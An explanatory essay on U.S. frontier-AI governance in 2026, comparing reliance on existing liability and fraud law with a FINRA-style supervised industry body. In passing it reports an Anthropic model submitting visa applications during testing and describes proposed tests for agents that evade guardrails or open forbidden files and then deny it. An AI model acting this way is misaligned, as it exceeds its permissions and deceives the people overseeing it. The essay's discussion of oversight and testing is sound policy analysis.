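# Whether frontier AI needs a new self-regulatory or standards body, or existing liability, fraud and consumer-protection law is enough

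## The question and the rules that exist now

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In 2026, American officials, company heads and legal scholars argued over what should happen before such a model reaches the public. Suppose a company has trained a model that finds and exploits security holes in software better than almost any human expert. Must somebody outside the company certify the model before release, or may the company release it on its own judgement, knowing that people it harms can sue and prosecutors can bring charges?

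American law already has both rules that apply before harm occurs (*ex ante*, in legal terms) and rules that apply afterward (*ex post*). A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence and approved it. A company can sell a new toaster without federal permission, but if the toaster burns down a house, the homeowner can sue the maker.

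After-harm rules require a victim and a court that looks back at what happened. They let the company, which knows its model best, decide how much testing is worth paying for. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but that reason is weakest where the damage would be too large to repair or pay for. Supporters of early intervention focus on these cases. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "catastrophic risks that demand ex ante intervention". Before-harm rules need no victim, but they require an examiner who knows what to look for, and they delay harmless releases along with dangerous ones. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, objected to such delays in July. He said progress would slow down if an agency made developers hire "a team of lawyers" to release a model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says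 Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

### Standards, audits, certificates and licences

People in this debate often use "regulation" or "oversight" to mean four different things. A standard is a written requirement, such as a hypothetical rule that a model must refuse at least 99 of 100 attempts by skilled testers to get working attack code out of it. An audit is an outsider's check on whether the developer meets its obligations. In this example, the auditor would make the 100 attempts or inspect the records of the staff who made them. Certification is a formal finding that the model or the developer meets the standard, and a company may seek it voluntarily, for instance to reassure customers. Licensing makes official permission a legal condition of release, so a company that releases a model without it breaks the law even if nobody is hurt.

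These can exist separately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes standards but does not regulate anyone. Auditors can start work without a common standard, but they can then only hold a company to its own promises. In September, just after California had registered its first AI inspectors, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, asked, "But what are they inspecting against?" (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). A politician can also reject licences and welcome audits. Krishnan promised in July that there would be no "FDA for AI", and within three months the same administration had persuaded six companies to accept outside auditors.

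### The law that already applies

"Existing law" here means the law that binds every business, with or without AI.

Negligence law lets an injured person recover money from someone whose carelessness caused the injury. A hospital that lost its records to a runaway AI agent might sue the developer for testing the agent carelessly.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause. It developed for physical goods such as cars and machinery, and lawyers disagree about how well it fits software.

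Fraud law covers deliberate deceit for gain, and both victims and prosecutors can use it. It applies to a swindler who uses a model to impersonate a bank, and would also apply to a developer that lied to investors about its model's safety.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act and similar state statutes, which state attorneys general enforce, prohibit unfair or deceptive practices. Officials can use these laws to pursue a company that advertises safeguards it does not have.

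Computer-crime statutes, which punish breaking into other people's systems, complete the list. Even AI developers are unsure how far the laws on it apply to them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and cited doubt about which laws might apply to chatbot harms.

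### How the question became urgent in 2026

In April Anthropic decided that its most capable model, Mythos, was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of defensive cybersecurity partners. The model's hacking abilities alarmed officials and business leaders, and the White House prepared an executive order. President Trump was due to sign a broad version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. He signed a narrower order on 2 June (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

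That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency assigns based on classified tests. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The scheme is narrower than its press coverage suggested. The tests concern cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons would not get the label. The 30 days also come before the model's release to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release.

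Section 3(c) bars reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under the existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. The order imposed no new duties on frontier developers.

Within weeks, the administration intervened much more forcefully when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using the company's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, which made significant changes to its Sol model before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The government later lifted both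 restrictions through informal negotiations, according to Thomas.

This episode complicates the choice between certification and lawsuits. About three weeks after an order that disclaimed preclearance, a developer found that the government could in practice stop a release by using a power Congress wrote to control exports. The terms on which the models came back were settled in private talks. Members of Congress later drafted bills on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the one that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

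Developers disliked the unpredictability, and several of them asked for a permanent system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal rules in June. Google modeled its framework on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas had proposed the same model in April. In mid-July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a federally supervised, industry-funded standards body to test frontier models. He told the news site Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised the idea.

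Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. The article, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relies on unnamed officials and leaves open questions such as who would pay for the regulator and what tests it would run. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. (By September Gadinis was describing a Treasury proposal for a body that would report to a Treasury official, so the design may have changed.) Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and Silicon Valley wanted consistency. Officials were also in a hurry because the Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a cheaper rival to the leading American models, and AI-related shares had fallen. Sacks saw the release as a reason for less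 oversight and said America was "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of models.

On 3 August, two days after the June order's deadline, the White House invited companies to review a new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Officials were also circulating a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, meaning a private body with binding rules under government supervision. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had stalled by late August.

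On 14 September Trump wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis takes the post as a fair warning about any federal regulator. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so an AI agency would do what the sitting president wanted. Congress offered no alternative, and the day after the post, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described members as far from consensus.

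Pressure kept building anyway, partly because of security incidents such as the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, over which OpenAI now faces a class action. On 29 September the White House unveiled a second executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, staff with enough authority to apply them, outside evaluation, and review by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find such complex models very hard to examine, and that agencies such as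 the Justice Department and the FBI would catch anyone who misused one. Together with the post, these remarks come close to a pure after-harm position, though they are hard to reconcile with what his Commerce Department did in June.

In October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is also among its leaders. Its first action, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, was to tell AI companies to report and correct any such behaviour immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as an unusual assertion of power by this administration. At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.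 Its members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### What binds a developer in December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tort, fraud, unfair-practices and computer-crime law | Binding on every business |
| California's frontier-model law | Binding since January: the largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
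| Export controls | Binding whenever the Commerce Department applies them, as it did to Anthropic in June |
| June executive order | Voluntary for developers |
| September accord | Voluntary, with deadlines but no penalties |
| FINRA-style industry body | Proposal only; the draft order stalled in August |
| Federal frontier-model bills | Proposals only |

The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York has also passed frontier-model legislation. No federal statute requires anyone to certify a frontier model before release.

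On 3 December the White House published the accord's deadlines, which it had agreed with the six companies (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, they are due a month before the standards, which each company will set for itself. Gadinis's question about what standard the inspectors are checking against therefore applies to the federal accord too.

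Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Three serious bills are in circulation, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would displace stronger state laws, whereas a bipartisan draft in June would have temporarily suspended some of those laws. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state rules. But Trump still opposes legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

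The participants divide into roughly four camps. Defenders of existing law argue that courts, prosecutors and consumer-protection agencies can already punish harmful conduct, and that a new body would add cost and delay and favour the largest companies. Supporters of a supervised industry body, including Hassabis and Thomas, want developers to fund an expert organisation that writes and enforces binding rules. They want a government agency to be able to overrule it. Gadinis and others want an independent board to write the standards and outside auditors to check compliance. Advocates of a government regulator, including the sponsors of the bills in Congress, think only public officials should make the final decision on whether a dangerous model may be released.

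## The case that existing law is enough

Two groups that agree on little else argue that existing law is enough without a new body. The market camp, made up of free-market writers and technology investors, wants few new rules of any kind. The enforcement camp, made up of former enforcement officials and antitrust scholars, thinks the government has been too gentle with technology companies and wants it to use the laws it has. Both camps start from the premise that AI companies answer to the same law as everyone else.

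### "No AI exemption"

The best-known wording of that premise comes from Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said in April 2023, at an event with officials from three other federal agencies. They had fairly ordinary harms in mind: software that amplified bias in hiring or lending, and scammers who used AI to deceive people on a large scale (O'Brien, 2023, *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will 'not hesitate to crack down'*). In March 2024 an audience member asked Khan when the law should treat an act differently because AI was involved. She repeated the line and said that price fixing and fraud are already illegal, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

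By September 2026, Lina Khan was claiming much more. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) quotes her post saying that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". An op-ed headlined "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants" made the same argument. She also defended it in a public radio interview, which *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026) introduced.

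The 2023 claim was about people who use AI to do something already illegal, while the 2026 claim is about companies that build and release a model, and it depends mainly on the model being "unvetted". No federal statute requires such vetting, so an official who wanted to punish a company for skipping it would have to persuade a court that skipping it was careless or unfair in itself.

Free-market advocates have adopted the slogan too. John Chisholm (2026) repeats it almost word for word in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, and adds that "Fraud is fraud, with or without AI." His main example is a Canadian dispute over an airline ticket.

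### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount afterward. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt took his claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline negligent.

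The tribunal reached this decision without any law specific to AI. It applied the same test it would have applied to a careless clerk's mistake, and found that the airline owed its customer reasonable care, that the information was wrong, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the customer lost money as a result. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

Chisholm cites the ruling to show that negligence law covers both the developers of AI and the businesses that deploy it. The ruling supports this only for the businesses, because Air Canada deployed the chatbot and the tribunal did not rule on the liability of whoever built it. A Canadian small-claims decision also does not bind American courts, though an American judge could easily reason the same way.

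The ruling is even weaker evidence about catastrophes. Moffatt knew who had given him the bad information and could prove it. The loss was small, money could repair it, and the airline could afford to pay. Suppose a criminal used a frontier model to shut down a chain of hospitals. The victims might never learn which model the criminal had used. The developer would argue that the criminal was the real cause (the section on tort law covers how courts handle that argument). The damage might exceed what the developer was worth, and no payment would bring back patients who had died. The case confirms that AI has no exemption from existing law, but it doesn't show whether that law is strong enough.

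### The market camp's argument

For Chisholm, the most important consideration is that general law governs conduct and harm, whatever tool a person uses. Antitrust law forbids price fixing by handshake or by algorithm. Wire-fraud statutes cover a swindler who clones somebody's voice, and securities law covers a company that lies to investors about how much AI it uses. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the scholarly version of this argument. He observes that the law treats a robber the same whether he carries a sword or a 3D-printed gun. A rule against robbery therefore outlasts rules about particular tools, which go out of date along with the tools.

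His favourite illustration is the elevator. In 1857 the first department store to install one removed it because frightened customers refused to ride. Courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to the new machines. Legislatures passed many special rules anyway, some of them silly. Minnesota required licensed elevator attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. New York barred women from running elevators before seven in the morning, apparently to protect them.

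Courts handled elevator injuries less well than Dickinson suggests. In an 1895 Wisconsin case he cites in a footnote, the judges dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. American courts took decades to abandon that rule. General law did apply to elevators during that time, but many people hurt by badly made ones could not sue the maker. The early statutes also dealt with brakes and the strength of ropes, which were roughly the protections passengers would have wanted.

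Supporters of existing law also argue that courts learn from experience. Thousands of judges decide real disputes, see what went wrong, and adjust the law a little each time. Chisholm trusts this process more than a statute drafted amid alarm, which could "harden premature assumptions into law". Dickinson adds that agencies often leave outdated rules in place because they find revising them slow and legally risky. *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, treats patience as valuable in itself, because a government that waits to see where problems arise keeps its options open.

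The argument for waiting while courts develop the law case by case is persuasive for harms that are frequent and small. Courts will learn a great deal from a thousand disputes over chatbots, and the harm done in the meantime will be tolerable. The argument is weak for a harm that might happen only once and be enormous, because courts could learn from it only after people had been injured, and the harm itself could eliminate the options that waiting was meant to preserve.

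Chisholm also distrusts regulators' incentives. If an agency approves a drug that kills someone, hearings and headlines follow. If it delays a drug that would have saved people, there is no scandal, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. Officials therefore lean toward saying no. The economist Mancur Olson explained that politics does not correct this bias because small groups with a lot at stake organize, unlike large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The people who would gain from faster innovation are numerous and scattered, so they have few lobbyists. Chisholm's example is a federal rule that requires operators to keep their drones in sight unless they get a waiver. Officials proposed relaxing it in 2025, and the change had still not taken effect when he wrote in October 2026.

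Anyone designing a licensing body for AI should worry about this asymmetry, but Olson's theory also implies pressure in the other direction. Frontier developers and their investors are a small, very well-organized group with a great deal at stake in fast releases. President Trump postponed his first executive order in May after calls from technology leaders. No patient waiting for an unapproved drug has such access. Some of the richest companies in the world would press a regulator of frontier models to approve releases, while fear of blame would push it to refuse, as it does drug regulators.

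The argument continues that regulation would benefit those same companies. Compliance costs that a large company can easily absorb can put a startup out of business, so rules meant to restrain the largest firms may protect them instead. With drones, Amazon and Alphabet can afford to seek approvals that small operators cannot. How far this applies to frontier AI depends on who has to comply. California's law places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, and a startup that builds on someone else's model is in a different position from one that trains its own. The concern is strongest for a challenger that is about to become large. A later section examines the record of existing industry regulators, which is better evidence than the drone example.

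Chisholm therefore offers legislators a test. Anyone proposing a rule that applies before harm occurs should name a specific danger, show why current law falls short, and fit the remedy to that gap. *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, from the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), a free-market think tank, likewise argues that legislators should explain exactly how existing law fails before they add to it. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, would reserve new governance for clear market failures and for cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development.

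Chisholm's test puts the burden of proof on new rules, but a writer can accept it and still think that rules for frontier models may meet it. Dickinson, who calls his article "a defense of doing less", concedes that new technology often requires some legal innovation, though he thinks changes to substantive law should be rare, modest and general. Kevin Frazier goes further. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he believes that highly capable models pose risks including cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, and that existing government systems are not suited to detecting those risks or judging whether the labs have dealt with them.

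### The enforcement camp's argument

Khan and her allies trust companies much less. In her September post she relied on a 1934 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* Keppel sold cheap candy to children in packages where a few pieces hid a coin, so buying it was a small gamble. Competitors who thought this was wrong lost business unless they copied it. The Court held that the FTC could stop this sales method even though it was not a crime, because it pushed rivals toward "a practice which they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

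Khan sees the same pattern in the race among AI developers. A company that releases a model without proper testing pushes its competitors to cut their own testing, and she argues that the law against "unfair methods of competition" already covers this. Her argument is ingenious and meets the market camp's demand for a law about conduct rather than tools. But someone would first have to bring a case, and the court would then have to extend the law considerably, from candy to frontier models.

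Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, sets out the fullest version of the case for existing law in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that the threat of liability influences companies more through their access to funding than through their executives' consciences, because capital markets will not fund a product that could bring ruinous lawsuits. Securities law strengthens this effect. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can stop the sale if the company hides them. If a company disclosed that its product might kill a great many people, Teachout expects that investors would stay away and that the company, knowing this, would not build it.

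That prediction is testable. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about lawsuits, which is much milder than a warning of mass death. If Teachout is right, franker disclosures should make money scarcer for the most dangerous projects. Investors might buy the shares anyway, either because they expect the lawsuits to fail or because a shareholder in a company that goes bankrupt loses only the price of the shares. That limit on losses is a weak point in her argument. An investor who can lose at most $1,000 has no financial reason to care whether the company does ten billion dollars of damage or a trillion, if either would bankrupt it.

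Teachout's second argument is about capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators. Companies would find it much harder to win over fifty state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and whistleblowers than a single federal regulator, and if one of them became lenient, another could still sue. This system already exists. National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) recounts how 44 attorneys general wrote to large AI companies in August 2025 about chatbots and children, warning that they would use the legal tools they had. But the article also warns of overlapping and sometimes conflicting legal theories. Teachout sees the overlap as a safeguard, but it could cost a startup as much as a regulator would.

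The enforcement camp has a practical reason to want many enforcers, because a law against unfair conduct deters nobody if the only federal agency that enforces it declines to act. Khan told viewers in October to take reports of investigations by the current administration "with a huge grain of salt" because, she said, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has made plain that Trump decides what the agency does (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Ferguson told senators in April that the FTC should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*, 2026). The agency has since opened a broad inquiry into several AI companies.

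Teachout's third argument is that AI companies are trying to escape ordinary law. They have asked for a special regulator, for federal law that overrides state law, and for immunity from antitrust law, and she thinks these requests amount to a single demand. She traces the habit to Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In her account, it blocked ordinary negligence and product-liability claims for three decades and led technology companies to expect rules of their own. Creating a new AI regulator could have the same effect if legislators gave up the right to sue in exchange for it.

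The danger she describes comes from the trade, so it would be serious in a scheme that shielded certified companies from lawsuits or suspended state laws. It is much smaller with a regulator whose rules add to existing law, and the three federal bills now in circulation would leave stronger state laws in place. AI companies also disagree about regulation. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, so at least one large developer would apparently rather keep the law as it is.

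Teachout thinks today's law is insufficient. She wants to "radically strengthen" it, with broader rights for private people to sue and better protection for whistleblowers, and to add new safety laws. She says expert agencies can help, provided that state officials and private lawsuits back them up. Khan takes a similar view. She said in the October interview that "Congress needs to legislate" and named railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as precedents. Drugs and nuclear plants both need official permission before anyone may sell or run them, which suggests that she doesn't think lawsuits are enough.

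### How much liability?

Both camps rely on legal liability to deter harm, but they disagree about how much of it they want. The position of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, shows how far apart they are. The firm's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that existing law covers harmful uses and that prosecutors may only need technical training and better coordination. Its companion, *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, warns that if people harmed by others' misuse of a general-purpose model kept winning lawsuits against its developer, liability could "dramatically suppress AI development" and leave the field to the richest companies.

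Teachout sees the purpose of liability as suppressing the dangerous part of AI development. The firm's warning also undercuts part of the market camp's case, since it means that lawsuits, like compliance costs, can favour incumbents. Chisholm writes that liability gives developers a strong reason to prevent harm, but liability too weak to frighten investors may also be too weak to give developers that reason.

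Ramzanali and Lenhart object to both camps. They argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they govern a new technology with laws written for other purposes, much as programmers build up "technical debt" when hasty fixes accumulate and make each new feature harder to add. Their leading example is the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June. Miller (2026), in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws*, reports that speakers at an August conference listed those controls alongside state consumer-protection cases as ways of policing AI with existing powers. Neither Chisholm nor Teachout was asking for export controls to be used this way. But officials who have only old laws will use whichever one works fastest, and that may leave no judge or jury to explain the result. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an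 expert agency instead.

### What would refute the claim

In the strongest version of the case for existing law, legislators should fix gaps in the general law, for instance by widening the right to sue or hiring engineers to help prosecutors. They should create a new body only for a danger that lawsuits and prosecutions could not control even after those repairs. Both camps could accept this principle, although they would disagree about the repairs. An accident would not refute the argument, just as a car crash does not prove that traffic law has failed.

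Several findings would be strong evidence against the view that existing law is enough. One is a credible estimate that a single release could do more damage than its developer and insurers could pay for, because larger awards would then add no deterrence. Another is a series of cases in which courts excuse developers because a criminal chose to misuse the model, while legislatures decline to change the rule. A third is evidence that investors kept funding a project after its developer had plainly disclosed a serious chance of mass casualties, because Teachout's mechanism would then have failed in the case she designed it for.

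The most direct refutation of the view that existing law is enough would be a documented case in which a developer's own tests showed that a model could cause a disaster, the company released it anyway, and no outsider had both the knowledge and the legal power to stop it. Frazier judges government systems poorly suited to detecting such risks, which suggests that this could happen. Such a case would meet Chisholm's demand for a specific danger that current law cannot reach, before anyone had been hurt.

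## The case for a supervised industry body

Supporters of a supervised industry body want someone outside the AI companies who can recognise a dangerous model and has the legal power to stop its release. They would base the body on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private organisation, but every firm that trades securities for customers has to belong to it, and so do the firm's individual brokers. Fees on the industry fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

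The SEC has governed markets through supervised industry bodies since 1934, but Congress did not generally require brokers to join one until 1983. Joseph Hoefer, of the firm Monument Advocacy, cites this history in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). He thinks membership in an AI body could also start as voluntary and become compulsory once officials know what works.

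FINRA writes the day-to-day rules for brokers, such as those on record-keeping, staff supervision and fraud, and the SEC has the final say. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to or delete parts of FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

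Suppose FINRA's examiners find that a broker has made needless trades in his customers' accounts to earn commissions. FINRA can fine him, make him repay the customers, suspend him or bar him from the business for good. A bar is a serious threat because he has no other regulator to join. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. If FINRA does nothing, the SEC can bring its own case.

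### Why supporters would not rely on lawsuits

Mark Thomas, who was a Harvard law student when he proposed a supervised industry body for AI in April, begins his argument with competition between developers. Anthropic had just dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI had cut the time it spent testing models before release. If a company tests its models for longer, it releases them later and may lose customers and investors. Thomas argues that a rule binding every developer would remove that disadvantage, and that ordinary tort law does not.

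But tort law also applies to every developer, so the argument about competition works only if developers do not expect to pay for the harm they cause. Thomas thinks they do not expect to pay for catastrophes, which would bankrupt them anyway. He also thinks insurance would not fill the gap. Even when private insurers pool together, they offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

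His other reasons are expertise and speed. The most important facts, such as a model's training data and safety test results, are inside the company, and a judge sees them only after somebody has sued. An industry body could pay market salaries and borrow engineers from the developers. It could also update a testing benchmark at once, as FINRA does with minor rule changes, while courts take years to settle a point of law. The speed advantage is smaller for major rules, because those take FINRA a few months, which is a long time in AI.

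Supporters of an industry body accept that existing law is enough for some AI products. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) argues that chatbots and other everyday products need no separate regulatory regime, starting from the same premise as Lina Khan and John Chisholm, that there is "no AI exemption" from existing law. Google wants a new body only for frontier models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This partly meets Chisholm's demand that advocates of new rules name a specific danger.

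### Four versions for AI

| Proposal (2026) | Models covered | Check before release | Supervising agency | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June | 10^26 training operations at first, then a capability test | Developer attests that it followed its own safety framework | Left open | Industry |
| Hassabis, July | Models above benchmark scores set by the body | Outside tests, up to 30 days ahead | Federal, but unnamed | Mostly industry |
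| Treasury plan, July | Not reported | Vetting, with the tests undecided | SEC | Undecided |
| Thomas, July | 10^26 training operations at first, then a capability test | Safety tests that the model must pass | An agency built from the Commerce Department's AI testing unit | Levy on computing providers |

Google's paper and the essay by the head of its AI laboratory differ more than the press coverage suggested. Google proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which in the near term would mostly check procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed the framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had done so. Companies could respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final, and the report would stay confidential. Compulsory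 audits of the models themselves might come later, once the FARO had standards to audit against. In his launch post, Google's president of global affairs called the audits voluntary (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

The proposal for outside tests up to 30 days before release comes from Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, credits it to Google, but Google's paper includes no such tests. Hassabis also says, in half a sentence, that the body should be able to coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories. This is by far the most drastic power in any of the four proposals.

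Less is known about the Treasury plan than about any other proposal. Sources disagree on whether the body would report to the SEC or to the Treasury. Under the July version it would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal, and both Thomas and the Council on Foreign Relations article repeat this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped write the plan, but that does not mean the Treasury would supervise the body. Google adds to the confusion by listing the Treasury, along with the departments of Commerce and Energy, among the agencies that could supervise it. Stavros Gadinis wrote in September that the body would be under a Treasury official, and he may have had a later draft in mind.

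The draft executive order stalled in August, but the idea may come back. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), and few officials know the FINRA model better.

### One model, from submission to appeal

None of the proposals describes the whole process, but Hassabis covers the testing and Thomas covers what happens when a model fails, which together make up most of it.

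Under Hassabis's plan, a developer that wants to release a model on 1 June would give the standards body access as early as 2 May. This would be voluntary in the first phase. The body would test the model on a set of benchmarks to see whether it counts as frontier-class. If the scores fall below the threshold, as they would for most models from startups and universities, the model would be exempt.

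This model scores above the threshold, so the body's staff test it together with federal agencies and national laboratories. They might give it a simulated company network to break into, and check how much it would help someone trying to make a pathogen. Hassabis also wants models tested as agents for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. An agent that opens a forbidden file and then denies it would fail such a test.

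At first the body would consult the developers when writing its tests, but a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Hassabis therefore wants the body to develop its own secret tests and to replace outdated ones, perhaps every three months.

Suppose the model does well on cyber and deception but badly on biology. In an example Thomas gave in April, a model that scores above a danger threshold on a biological benchmark must undergo further safety tests. If those results are also inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or the body can block the release. The developer might train the model to refuse questions about pathogens and then resubmit it.

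A developer can contest the finding. Thomas wants most disputes to end in an agreement about how to fix the model. If the two sides cannot agree, the body makes a formal ruling, which the developer can appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court. He sets no deadlines for these steps. Frontier models go out of date within months, so a model might be obsolete by the time its developer won in court. Most developers would therefore probably accept the remedy even when they thought it was unnecessary, which would give the examiners a good deal of informal power.

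In the voluntary phase, nothing in Hassabis's plan would stop the developer from ignoring the finding and releasing the model on 1 June anyway. He would make passing the tests a condition of release in the United States once the testing method has proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that it has. Once passing is mandatory, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer under Thomas's rules. If the body failed to act, the supervising agency could do so itself.

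Thomas thinks only Congress can make the system compulsory. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and the government could refuse to buy AI from companies that ignored the resulting standards. Losing federal contracts would hurt developers, so they would have little choice but to comply.

Thomas would also apply the safety tests to models that developers use only internally. A review timed to public release misses these models. The Anthropic model that submitted visa applications did so during testing, when a release review might not have begun.

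### Thomas's design

Thomas published a much more detailed version in July that changed several of his earlier choices. Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Thomas wants a test of capability to replace it eventually, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. Google has the same objection but accepts the threshold as a placeholder.

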